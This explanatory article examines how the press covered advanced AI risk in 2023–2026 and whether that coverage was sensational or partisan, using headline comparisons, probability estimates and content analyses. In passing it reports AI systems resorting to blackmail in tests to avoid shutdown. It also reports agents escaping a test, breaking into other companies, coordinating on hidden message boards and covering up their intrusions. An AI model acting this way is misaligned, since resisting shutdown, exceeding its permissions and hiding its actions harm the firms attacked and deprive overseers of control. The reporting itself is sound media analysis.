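# Press coverage of advanced AI risk and the charges of sensationalism and partisan bias

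## What does it mean to call news coverage of AI risk sensational or partisan?

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that very capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause catastrophic harm, either because people lose control of them or because people misuse them, for example to make a biological weapon. The most severe form is existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. News organisations have reported warnings about these risks for years, but did so far more heavily in September 2026, after researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Critics from opposing political camps called the reporting alarmist, slanted or useful to AI companies, while others complained that the press still plays down the danger.

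People fear losing control of AI because a system given a goal works out the steps itself, and some of those steps may be dangerous or illegal. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a case from that summer in which some 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) inside OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked into another company to solve a problem. Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity* describes the longer-term worry that companies might connect AI to power grids, stock markets and weapons, and that a later system might resist attempts to shut it down.

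People inside the companies warn of this because they expect to build such systems soon and doubt that anyone will understand them well enough. Coxon made this complaint about both Anthropic and OpenAI. Their chief executives have used similar language. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for halting the race, cites Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10 to 25%, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, who called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Many specialists disagree. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that an escaped virus is the thing to worry about.

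### Framing and agenda setting

Framing means selecting and stressing some aspects of an issue in a way that favors a particular reading. Suppose a company's AI agents leave a test environment and damage another firm's servers. One editor writes "AI agents break out of test and attack rival firm". Another writes "Firm left its AI test unguarded, and a rival paid for it". Both headlines could fit the same accurate story, but the first invites readers to fear the AI and the second to blame the company's management, and they suggest different remedies. A frame does not commit a writer to one side. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) uses a "boon and bane" frame that includes portrayals of AI both as the cure for everything and as the end of humanity.

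Agenda setting is the influence of news on which issues people think are important. A long government report might have one chapter on loss of control and another on recruitment software. "Report warns AI could escape human control" and "Report warns AI hiring tools shut out older workers" would both be fair headlines for it. One headline has little effect, but if editors run the first kind on the front page for a month, readers will probably come to rank loss of control higher among their worries, even those who think the warnings are nonsense.

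### Five charges

People who object to the coverage tend to make several complaints at once. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) wrote that the press had told the public something untrue, that it had hyperventilated while doing so, and that the tech industry had talked it into this. Each complaint could be right while the others are wrong. For example, a newspaper can put a lurid headline on a true and well-sourced story.

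One complaint is that there is too much coverage of AI risk. The Los Angeles Times commentary *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) objected that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the subject. Counting stories would support the complaint if those about extinction crowd out reporting on problems such as job losses or pollution from data centres, and would weaken it if they are a small share of coverage. But whether there is too much coverage also depends on how much attention the danger deserves, which a count can't establish.

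Tone is a matter of headlines, pictures and choice of words. Science and Culture Today's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026) called the coverage a "highly convenient panic" and listed three headlines from Wired and Gizmodo as evidence. The headlines are certainly alarming. Whether they are too alarming could mean either of two things. Perhaps the headline promises more than the story under it delivers, which anyone can check by reading both. Or perhaps the headline is more frightening than the real danger justifies, and then the critic needs an estimate of the real danger. (Gizmodo's headline quoted Coxon, so a reader who finds it shrill is partly objecting to Coxon.)

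To show that coverage is false, a critic must identify a particular statement and evidence that contradicts it. Bode claimed the press had reported that software had gained human-level awareness and was poised to kill everybody. Articles would confirm this charge if reporters asserted these things in their own voice, but not if they accurately reported that named researchers fear extinction, even if those researchers are badly mistaken.

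The charge can also concern who gets to speak, which Zai and colleagues call "standing". In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening*, the media researcher Felix Simon said that reporters tend to accept AI developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto said that they rarely go back to see whether a product worked. To test the charge, a researcher can list everyone quoted in a set of articles, note their employers and views, and look for any outsider who checked the claims. The charge is right if the list is lopsided and no outsider checked the claims, and wrong if the list is varied and the checking was real. But giving two positions equal room when the evidence for them is unequal is also a fault, known as false balance.

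Political slant is a consistent choice of stories, sources or wording that favours one political side. A single loaded article is very weak evidence of slant, so outlets of different politics have to be compared over many events, as *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) does for left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States. The charge of slant fails if both groups treat the same events alike. If they differ, at least one group is slanted, but the comparison alone cannot show whether both are.

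### Why sensationalism is hard to establish

Coverage is sensational when it arouses more alarm or excitement than the reported evidence supports. For familiar dangers, a critic can compare the alarm with a record of harm. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz that people wrongly see airliners as more dangerous than cars, and accident figures confirm this. A critic can't make the same comparison for human extinction because no such figures exist.

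People instead offer p(doom) ("probability of doom"), a personal estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. Some of these estimates come from organised exercises. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute questioned AI specialists and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports on a project in which AI programs do the forecasting. He also quotes the estimate by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that set off much of the September coverage. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet.

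| Who made the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, average | AI causes human extinction | by 2100 | 0.38% | 80,000 Hours |
| AI specialists, average | AI causes human extinction | by 2100 | 3% | 80,000 Hours |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | by 2030; by 2100 | 0.08%; 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
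| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people | by 2030; by 2100 | 1%; 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI forecasting programs | AI kills roughly a billion people | by 2030; by 2050 | under 0.5%; under 5% | Harford |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | within a decade of September 2026 | over 10% | Harford |
| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg | Extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control | by 2050 | 60–80% | Omni |

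Estimates of the chance of "doom" vary partly because people are answering different questions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give no timeframe and that "doom" can mean extinction, some other existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. But experts also disagree when they answer the same question. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania discusses a 2022 chart in which experts' estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 range from 0.1% to 100%, spread fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

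There is also no agreed way to find out who is right. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that these numbers, unlike almost every other forecast the public sees, do not come from a validated model or method, and that putting a figure on a guess makes it look like a measurement. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 and warned about the technology, called 10% "not unreasonable" in an interview that Harford cites, but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* concedes that no objective probability is available, but concludes that the warnings still deserve a serious hearing because so many knowledgeable people, including some who built these systems, assign a substantial probability to catastrophe.

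Someone who holds that the risk cannot be estimated at all has no grounds for saying that the press exaggerates or understates its size. Such a critic can still say that reporters present guesses as findings. Michael Vermeer, a specialist in technology and security at the research organisation RAND, comes close to this in the Los Angeles Times commentary, which complains that people present "prophecies" of extinction as quantitative forecasts. Vermeer and colleagues have also addressed the size of the risk. They examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction, and concluded that anyone attempting to cause it would face major obstacles. A critic who accepts that argument has a rough benchmark for judging coverage, though Hubinger would reject it.

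Forecasting smaller disasters partly solves this problem, because people can check those forecasts against events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, and a roughly one in four chance that one would happen by 2031. In a few years, early results will give some evidence about whose judgement to trust on the larger question, but probably not enough to determine the right tone for a headline in 2026.

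The right amount of alarm depends on the stakes as well as the odds. A 1% chance that everyone dies would be front-page news by most standards, so an editor could agree with the less worried experts in the table and still defend a great deal of coverage.

### What readers can check without knowing the risk

Readers can test coverage for sensationalism or partisanship in several ways without taking a view on how dangerous AI is. They can check whether the people quoted said the words attributed to them, whether the facts are right, how wide a range of people the reporter consulted, and whether the headline matches the article.

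Such checks turn up several errors in coverage of Hubinger's forecast. The original wording was "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", which from September 2026 runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times explainer reported this correctly in its body, but its summary said "this decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the sentence exactly but then restated it as a chance of destruction by 2030. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) also moved the deadline to 2030, about six years too early, and credited the forecast to a "whistleblower", though it was Coxon who had resigned. The most likely explanation for the wrong date is that the forecast was merged with Coxon's statement that AI's builders believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gave no percentage. An error that makes the news scarier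 does not by itself show that the writer wanted to scare anyone. Shendruk was arguing against trusting the number, and the Irish Times article gave most of its space to a philosopher who thinks such predictions are close to worthless.

Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* does better on these tests than its title might suggest. The headline attributes the claim to researchers. The article quotes Nate Soares, who thinks extinction is the most likely outcome. It also quotes Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who objects that nobody could disprove such a prediction, and Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor who explains why a lethal virus is so hard to make. Only the choice of the word "apocalypse" has to be judged against the benchmark.

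### What content analysis measures

Most of the systematic evidence about coverage comes from content analysis, in which researchers code and count features in a defined sample of texts or broadcasts. They choose outlets, dates and search terms, write rules for what counts as, say, an extinction story or a sceptical source, and apply the rules to every item by hand or with software. With hand coding, two people often code some of the same items separately to check whether their results agree.

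The choice of search terms and coding method affects what a study of news coverage can detect. Zai and colleagues took one quality newspaper and one tabloid from each of four countries and searched for the full phrase "artificial intelligence". They left out "AI" because it returned too much irrelevant text, such as authors' initials, so their search would have missed articles that used only the abbreviation. They also compared hand coding with software on the same debate. The software identified topics fairly reliably, but it overcounted politicians and undercounted journalists because it looks for names, and an article can name people who say nothing in it. It was also poor at telling what position a speaker took. This is a serious weakness for studying coverage of AI risk, because an article that repeats an extinction forecast to rebut it contains much the same frightening vocabulary as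 one that endorses it.

Even an accurate count of news stories can't show whether the danger warranted the coverage. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) found that three leading US dailies tended to write about AI in a cautious tone and to cover present uses more than speculative futures. An editor who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in ten thousand would consider that sensible, while one who puts it at one in ten might consider it a failure to warn people, even if both accepted every number in the study.

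## How have newspapers and broadcasters presented advanced AI as a threat?

At the end of May 2023 a group of AI researchers and executives published a 22-word statement. They called for the risk of extinction from AI to become "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. CJR's *Q&A* (2023), an interview in a journalism magazine, recounts how the press received the statement. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind it, told the New York Times that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The statement was also short enough for reporters to print in full, and it already included a comparison with nuclear war.

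Some of the coverage was sceptical from the start. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who accused "AI bros" of shouting about a monster to distract people from harms such as data theft and wasteful energy use. But that May the Bulletin's chief executive had co-written a Newsweek piece headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". TIME put the words "The End of Humanity" on a cover in June.

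### October 2025 to April 2026

In October 2025 the New York Times published "The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World", an essay by Stephen Witt. Howard Kurtz, a media critic at Fox News, highlighted a passage in which Yoshua Bengio, the most-cited living researcher in any field, spoke of losing sleep over the thought that an AI might design a virus to eliminate humanity. Witt also quoted Meta's AI chief, who expects an era of prosperity, but Kurtz bet that readers would remember Bengio. Around the same time the Washington Post ran a piece in which Eric Oliver, a professor at the University of Chicago, wrote that some industry leaders put the chance of such a cataclysm at 25%. He added that the data behind these estimates "remains mysterious". Both pieces discussed fears and forecasts rather than new events.

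The next month Anderson Cooper interviewed Anthropic's Dario Amodei on the CBS programme *60 Minutes*. According to the CBS News transcript, *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning*, Cooper began by saying that it "might seem like bad business" for a company worth $183 billion to disclose that its models had resorted to blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down, and that Chinese hackers had used them to attack foreign governments. He added that the candour didn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's profits. Amodei thought AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, a claim Cooper called "shocking".

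In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, a safety specialist at Anthropic, resigned, warning that the world was "in peril". The Independent described a wave of speculation about what Sharma might have seen inside the company. ABC's breakfast show Good Morning America covered the story in *Expert at AI company resigns with warning of 'world in peril'* (2026), with a reporter from the news site Axios as the guest.

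Two months later Anthropic announced a model called Mythos and declined to release it to the public. PBS, the American public broadcaster, reported the company's view that Mythos was so powerful that a public release could cause widespread disruption, and said that more than 40 technology companies would get access to look for weaknesses in their systems. The danger PBS described was that the wrong people might use the model for hacking, a much narrower worry than extinction. In its account, the evidence for that danger came from Anthropic.

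### The summer's AI break-ins

In late July 2026 OpenAI announced that some of its agents had escaped its control during a test and broken into Hugging Face, another AI company. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in the left-wing magazine The Nation, lists what came out afterwards. Anthropic disclosed that its agents had broken into four other companies, and Meta disclosed one such case. In late August outside researchers published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face break-in. They found that about 1,200 agents had taken part, planned the attack on message boards they had secretly built, and then tried to cover it up. In September OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had also broken into a German wiki, as Reuters had already reported, and into RubyGems, a code repository used by programmers worldwide. OpenAI called the agents' actions at RubyGems "benign".

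Witt's 2025 essay had relied on a worried scientist's fears. By September 2026, these disclosures had given reporters intrusions with dates and named victims, and the companies responsible had admitted several of them. Security researchers also reported raids on more than two dozen sites that OpenAI had not acknowledged. In a segment carried by the Oregon station KLCC (2026) on 9 September, an NPR reporter described the Hugging Face case before turning to any forecast. Researchers had told the reporter it was striking that the agents worked among themselves when they could have alerted a human.

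### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and announced it in a series of posts on X. Coxon had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reproduces much of the text. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, that both were "gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Coxon also anticipated the charge that this was a marketing stunt, writing that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit to fear in private.

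Two senior Anthropic employees, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed Coxon. Hubinger gave the estimate of more than 10% within a decade, and Marks wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) put all three statements together the next day. Their support made the story much harder to dismiss as one unhappy ex-employee's complaint.

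News reports treated the size of the audience as part of the story. Harding's *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits* reported 86 million views on Wednesday morning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported over 110 million later that day. Forlini (2026), an AI reporter at Fortune, put the figure at more than 150 million by Thursday afternoon. X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so fewer people saw it than these figures suggest, but another Fortune article (2026) described the views as "over 100 million accounts".

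That article also discusses why Coxon's warning spread so much further than the news of Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023. It argues that when Hinton left, ChatGPT was five months old, coverage of AI mainly expressed astonishment, and few politicians would discuss extinction. In 2026, senators as far apart politically as Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz took up the subject within two days. The summer's break-ins probably also helped, since Coxon could point to something that had already happened.

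Outlets disagreed about how important Coxon was. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) expressed surprise that "a low-level Anthropic employee for all of four months" had driven the national conversation. *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), the write-up of Coxon's appearance on the conservative host Megyn Kelly's show, used a word that suggests someone has revealed hidden wrongdoing. But Coxon mostly revealed what colleagues believed, and two of them promptly said so themselves.

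### The interviews

Within a day Coxon had appeared on NBC, on CNN with Anderson Cooper and on Fox News with Bret Baier. *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026), from the Argentine news site Infobae, compares the three interviews and notes that Coxon corrected the headlines during them. On NBC, Coxon said that current models pose no significant risk, and on CNN that the worst they can do is hack something. The danger would come in perhaps one, two or three years, once AI systems could improve themselves without human help. Coxon made this distinction more than once in the full interviews, but anyone who saw only the line about the end of the decade would have missed it.

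Baier asked whether Coxon had worked with anyone else on the campaign, and Coxon answered "Not at all". The Silicon Valley publication Pirate Wires later reported that a communications firm linked to AI safety advocates had helped to arrange interviews, and said it had seen an email from the firm offering interviews with Coxon for 9 September. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the investigation did not dispute Coxon's claims about AI. If the report is right, the number of interviews in those first days is a poor measure of how many newsrooms thought of the story unprompted. But the firm's involvement doesn't explain the number of views on X, and networks often turn down publicists' offers.

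In Britain, the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Hinton about Hubinger's estimate on 9 September. When Hinton agreed that 10% was not unreasonable, the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow… oh my God" and asked how AI could kill everyone. Hinton at first thought it was not worth speculating, but when pressed for an example he mentioned engineered viruses, cyberattacks and the chaos an AI could cause just by talking to people. The programme posted the clip, and The Poke's *Victoria Derbyshire's eye-opening response to the threat posed by AI to humanity* (2026) collected the reactions, including "You know it's getting real when the anchors are breaking character."

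Other programmes gave the story less prominence. CNN's *What We Know with Max Foster* (2026) placed Coxon fourth in its 9 September rundown, behind attacks on tankers in a war between the United States and Iran, oil at $100 a barrel and a Republican convention. PBS's evening programme discussed the resignation with a Wall Street Journal reporter that night, in PBS News' *AI researcher warns companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Its written report, PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), began with a researcher leaving because AI companies were not acting responsibly and mentioned "potential to elude human control", while many other reports led with the death of humanity.

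### The weekend of Amodei's essay

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", asking the industry to slow down. He warned that otherwise a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. His competitors responded quickly, according to *They're Building Skynet!!* (Cochrane, 2026), a podcast episode that reviews the coverage. Altman agreed, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis endorsed the direction but wanted work on the details.

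By then the coverage itself had become news. In *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post*, published on 13 September, Kurtz (2026) described a flood of doomsday reporting and raised questions about hype and the industry's motives.

Network television made the essay its main story on Monday 14 September. Savannah Guthrie opened NBC's *Today* with the words "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers were saying humanity itself was at risk. The guest was Josh Tyrangiel of The Atlantic. Asked how worried people should be, Tyrangiel said "Extremely worried", and described the Hugging Face break-in. Guthrie went on to speak of "apocalyptic outcomes". These quotations come from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a hostile column by Tim Graham, so they are presumably the most dramatic moments of a longer segment. (In May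 PBS (2026) had invited Tyrangiel on to give examples of AI doing good. The two appearances needn't conflict, since OpenAI disclosed the break-in between them.)

That evening David Muir began ABC's *World News Tonight* with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax", and set him against three rival AI executives who agreed that it was time to slow down. Graham dates this broadcast to 15 September, but Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, posted soon after 1 a.m. that day, quotes Muir greeting viewers on "a very busy Monday night", so ABC must have aired it on the 14th. NBC's morning opening was about whether humanity would survive, while ABC's was at least as much about a political fight, which viewers could follow without an opinion on whether AI is dangerous. Bonilla, who writes for a conservative group that monitors the media,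 thought CBS had been more nuanced that evening and had let viewers decide for themselves.

PBS News also covered the dispute that Monday, in *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls* (2026). Its guest was Stephen Witt, whose Times essay had appeared eleven months earlier.

The next morning, Joe Scarborough of MS NOW went further than most news presenters. According to TheWrap's *'Morning Joe' Slams Trump's Aggressive Pro-AI Stance*, he called the pace of AI "the issue of our time" and said that AI shutting down banks or power grids "most likely will happen" unless Washington got serious. Guthrie and Muir had both attributed their most alarming lines to other people, but Scarborough made this prediction himself, on a programme that mixes news with opinion. He also called the technology's promise "extraordinary" and complained about absolutists on both sides.

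### How newspapers and news agencies wrote it up

The Wall Street Journal reported that Coxon did not want to take part in "an industrywide rush" to build self-improving systems, and feared that they could get out of control and destroy humanity. The Daily Wire quoted the sentence in a critical commentary, which objected that the article only "eventually" mentioned how recently Coxon had joined Anthropic. The Journal presented the extinction claim as the reason for a career decision, which is mild compared with "Doomsday warning!", though the Journal and NBC were both reporting what people in the industry believed.

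The Associated Press's *New Warnings About the Risks of AI to Humanity* (2026) gave readers more history, saying the warnings had "revived a long-running debate" over whether AI could escape human control and whether companies were doing enough to prevent it. The agency sells its reports to papers across the political spectrum, which may be one reason for the even tone. The Washington Post carried another of its reports, by Stan Choe, on Amodei's essay. According to Cochrane's summary, Choe described the essay's proposals and the recent incidents, but also quoted Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, as saying everyone now realised "that they're building Skynet". Skynet is the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films.

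### From mid-September to late October

The next stories tried to answer the question Derbyshire had asked Hinton. On 15 September, NPR noted that fears of AI wiping out humanity were surging and asked whether and how this could happen (Brumfiel, 2026, *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*). Two days later, Scripps News published its explainer on how AI might cause the apocalypse. The summary said that AI "could exterminate humanity within the decade", but attributed the claim to people in the industry. A wire story of 23 September, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), described an unstoppable disease, nuclear war and a thought experiment in which AI turns the whole Earth into paper-clip factories.

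New disclosures kept the subject in the news. On 17 September OpenAI announced six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, and Coxon discussed them that evening on PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026). Ten days later CBS News' *Will artificial intelligence really kill us all?* counted at least 13 incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in.

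By the end of the month much of the argument had moved to regulation. Judging by Houck's complaint in *We Are DOOMED* (2026), ABC and CBS reported critically on a White House AI summit that produced no new rules. RadarOnline's *'This Is More Sobering Than I Imagined'* (2026) describes Coxon's appearance on the late-night comedy programme *The Daily Show* on 5 October, in which Jon Stewart admitted to being "dumbstruck". Coxon told Stewart that people at Anthropic were asking whether the model they would train in a year's time could take over the world, and that their current answer was "probably not". On 23 October the same outlet covered an estimate by Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, that there is a one in three chance AI will kill humanity within ten years.

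### Five recurring devices

Some stories focus on insiders who quit. Sharma in February and Coxon in September both became news by leaving Anthropic, and Joe Benton, from one of its safety teams, followed on 11 September. CBS also interviewed Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier in protest. These stories appeal to editors because outsiders can't inspect what the companies are building, and someone who gives up a well-paid job to issue a warning is probably sincere. RadarOnline pointed out that Coxon left two months before gaining the right to Anthropic shares, though Coxon still holds a stake in OpenAI. But sincere people can still be wrong about the future. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wrote on X that asking Coxon about extinction was like asking "your AC guy about climate change". Business Today's *Strong chance that we could all die*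 printed this alongside the warning, and added that Delangue later offered to help with Amodei's proposals.

**The quoted probability.** A percentage is short enough for any headline, and from September 2026 one turned up in much of the coverage.

| Date | Where it appeared | Chance of catastrophe | Credited to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Washington Post | 25% | "Some industry leaders" | Fox News |
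| 9 September 2026 | BBC *Newsnight* | 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" | Hinton | The Poke |
| 9 September 2026 | Axios | 10%, 20%, "sometimes far higher" | Leading AI researchers | Axios |
| 14 September 2026 | ABC *World News Tonight* | Over 10% within a decade | "A former AI researcher" | Fox News |
| 27 September 2026 | CBS | Over 10% within a decade | Coxon | CBS News |
| 23 October 2026 | RadarOnline | One in three within ten years | Turner | RadarOnline |

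The figure that ABC and CBS used came from Hubinger, who had not left Anthropic, but it had been misattributed to a more famous researcher who had quit. Amodei, who had previously given odds of 10 to 25%, declined to give a new number when Cooper asked on CNN that September. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* reports his explanation that a percentage makes the outcome sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments decide to do. This is a fair objection to most of the table, because only CBS quoted a condition with the number, saying the chance applied "if we don't change the way things are going".

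News coverage has used pandemics and nuclear war both as comparisons for AI risk and as ways AI could kill people. The 2023 statement used them to rank AI among the world's priorities. Coxon told Baier that people know how to control nuclear weapons but do not yet know how to control AI, and Infobae reports that Fox made this its headline. (Fox's own article, Shea (2026), *Researcher who departed AI role over fears of racing into extinction*, led with a different remark, that people in the industry are "begging" for regulation.) In other stories, AI causes the disaster. Bengio feared an AI-designed pathogen, and the wire story of 23 September described a scenario in which AI starts a nuclear war. Readers may not notice the difference, but someone can say that AI deserves as much attention as pandemics without believing that it will cause one.

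Journalists sometimes made the comparison with science fiction themselves, as when CJR's interviewer brought up Skynet, with an apology, in 2023. In 2026 the people giving the warnings often supplied it. Coxon said that AI development "doesn't look that different from" *Terminator*, and CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) used the line in its summary. In *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026), on NPR's *All Things Considered*, Coxon compared superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*, because each company believes that it must get the ring before someone worse does. That comparison explains a motive, and it is probably more useful to a listener than another killer robot. CBS's piece of 27 September opened by describing humans losing control to computers as one of science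 fiction's oldest plots, then said that this had actually happened at OpenAI over the summer. A month later RadarOnline's *Ex-Google Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Mankind' in the Next Decade* (2026) ended with a list of films, including *The Matrix* and *I, Robot*, that gave readers no information about Turner's argument.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned about his own company's product on *60 Minutes* in 2025, over Mythos in the spring and again in the September essay. In late September he told CBS that the industry had "lied to people" about the risks for too long. People usually talk up what they sell, so a chief executive who does the reverse makes news. NBC News put that reversal in its headline, *Tech companies sound alarm on AI* (2026). In 2025 Cooper remarked that candour had not hurt Anthropic's business, which usefully showed viewers that a warning can also be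 good for a brand.

### Television, newspapers and magazines

Television relied most on insiders appearing in person and on presenters' reactions. Derbyshire's "oh my God" and Stewart's astonishment showed viewers how to feel about a number, and both reactions soon circulated as news items without the rest of the interviews. Long interviews also let guests qualify their claims, which the opening seconds of a bulletin leave no time for. When Scott Detrow of NPR asked Coxon for specifics, Coxon spent several minutes on how an AI might resist being switched off and admitted that much of it sounded like science fiction.

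News articles generally attributed the same claims to a named person. Harding's article in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, quoted "Kill Us All" in its headline and reported the resignation without mocking it. The Daily Wire's commentary on "AI hysteria" took the opposite position. The Times essay of October 2025 had a more frightening title than the Associated Press report published eleven months later, after real break-ins had occurred.

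Magazines had the space to tell the events in order and argue from them. Futrelle compared the summer's disclosures to cockroaches, since the first one is rarely alone, and concluded, "Be afraid, and regulate aggressively." A news report would normally leave such a conclusion to its sources. The article also included details that television mostly left out, such as the agents' message boards and investigator Ajeya Cotra's judgement that the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Forlini complained in Fortune that Coxon had left the public anxious without saying what anyone should do.

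Headlines from one organisation could differ as much as those from rivals. On 14 September, NBC's morning viewers heard "Doomsday warning!" The same day, a local station in Arizona posted on its website an NBC report that began with "a new push" by industry leaders to slow down a race.

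## What do systematic counts of AI coverage show?

Content analyses count routine stories as well as the extreme headlines that critics of press coverage usually quote. Most researchers who have analysed AI coverage this way found that more of it was favourable than hostile, and that only a small part concerned human extinction or loss of control. Even the newest of these studies covers only the period up to the end of June 2026, so they show what was normal before the September surge but provide no direct evidence about the surge itself.

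### Three American dailies before ChatGPT

Vicsek and colleagues tested the common claim that the press hypes AI. They searched a database for articles on AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published online between 1 July 2021 and 30 June 2022, and kept the 208 that dealt with AI in the title or first paragraph. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 points, such as which benefits and drawbacks it mentioned, whom it quoted, and whether it was about the past, the present or the future. Their agreement on a test batch was generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

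| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% |
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% |

The overall lead for benefits comes from the Journal, a business paper that supplied almost half the sample. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would average about 42% and costs about 40%.

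The most common drawback, mentioned in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. About a quarter mentioned problems of power and regulation, and a quarter mentioned bias or inequality. Only five of the 208 articles raised massive job losses, and only "a few" raised a threat to humanity's existence. A Washington Post article did say "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern", but this kind of writing was rare even in the Post. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and when it did, the article was usually criticising it as overblown.

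Negative coverage of AI is not always alarming. An article counts as negative whether it calls AI clumsy and overrated or warns that AI will kill everyone. In 2021 and 2022, the first kind was far more common. A high share of negative stories is therefore not proof of alarmism unless the stories were negative about AI's dangers.

The word "hype" causes a similar confusion. Vicsek and colleagues use it to mean grandiose promises about a technology combined with a rise in the number of articles. They found few such promises, mostly a sentence or two linked to someone with a stake in the product. Complaints that AI had fallen short of its makers' earlier promises were rather more common. They concluded that coverage was in a mild phase of disappointment, but that conclusion is about exaggerated benefits. The small number of articles that mentioned the danger at all is better evidence on whether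 the press exaggerated it.

The results on sources bear on the charge that reporters depend too much on the industry. Fifty-two articles quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, and 71% of them stressed benefits. Another 41 quoted nobody with a stake, and only 12% of those stressed benefits. Part of this gap must come from the subject matter, since a story about a product launch needs a quote from the maker and one about biased software needs a quote from a critic. Reporters also sometimes supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% of those in the New York Times still stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Journal.

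In that period, articles that quoted an AI company were usually positive. Articles that cited former employees were more negative, with 56% stressing costs, though there were only 32 of them. By September 2026, current and former employees were making the most frightening claims in the news, so the link between quoting company sources and positive coverage may well have weakened.

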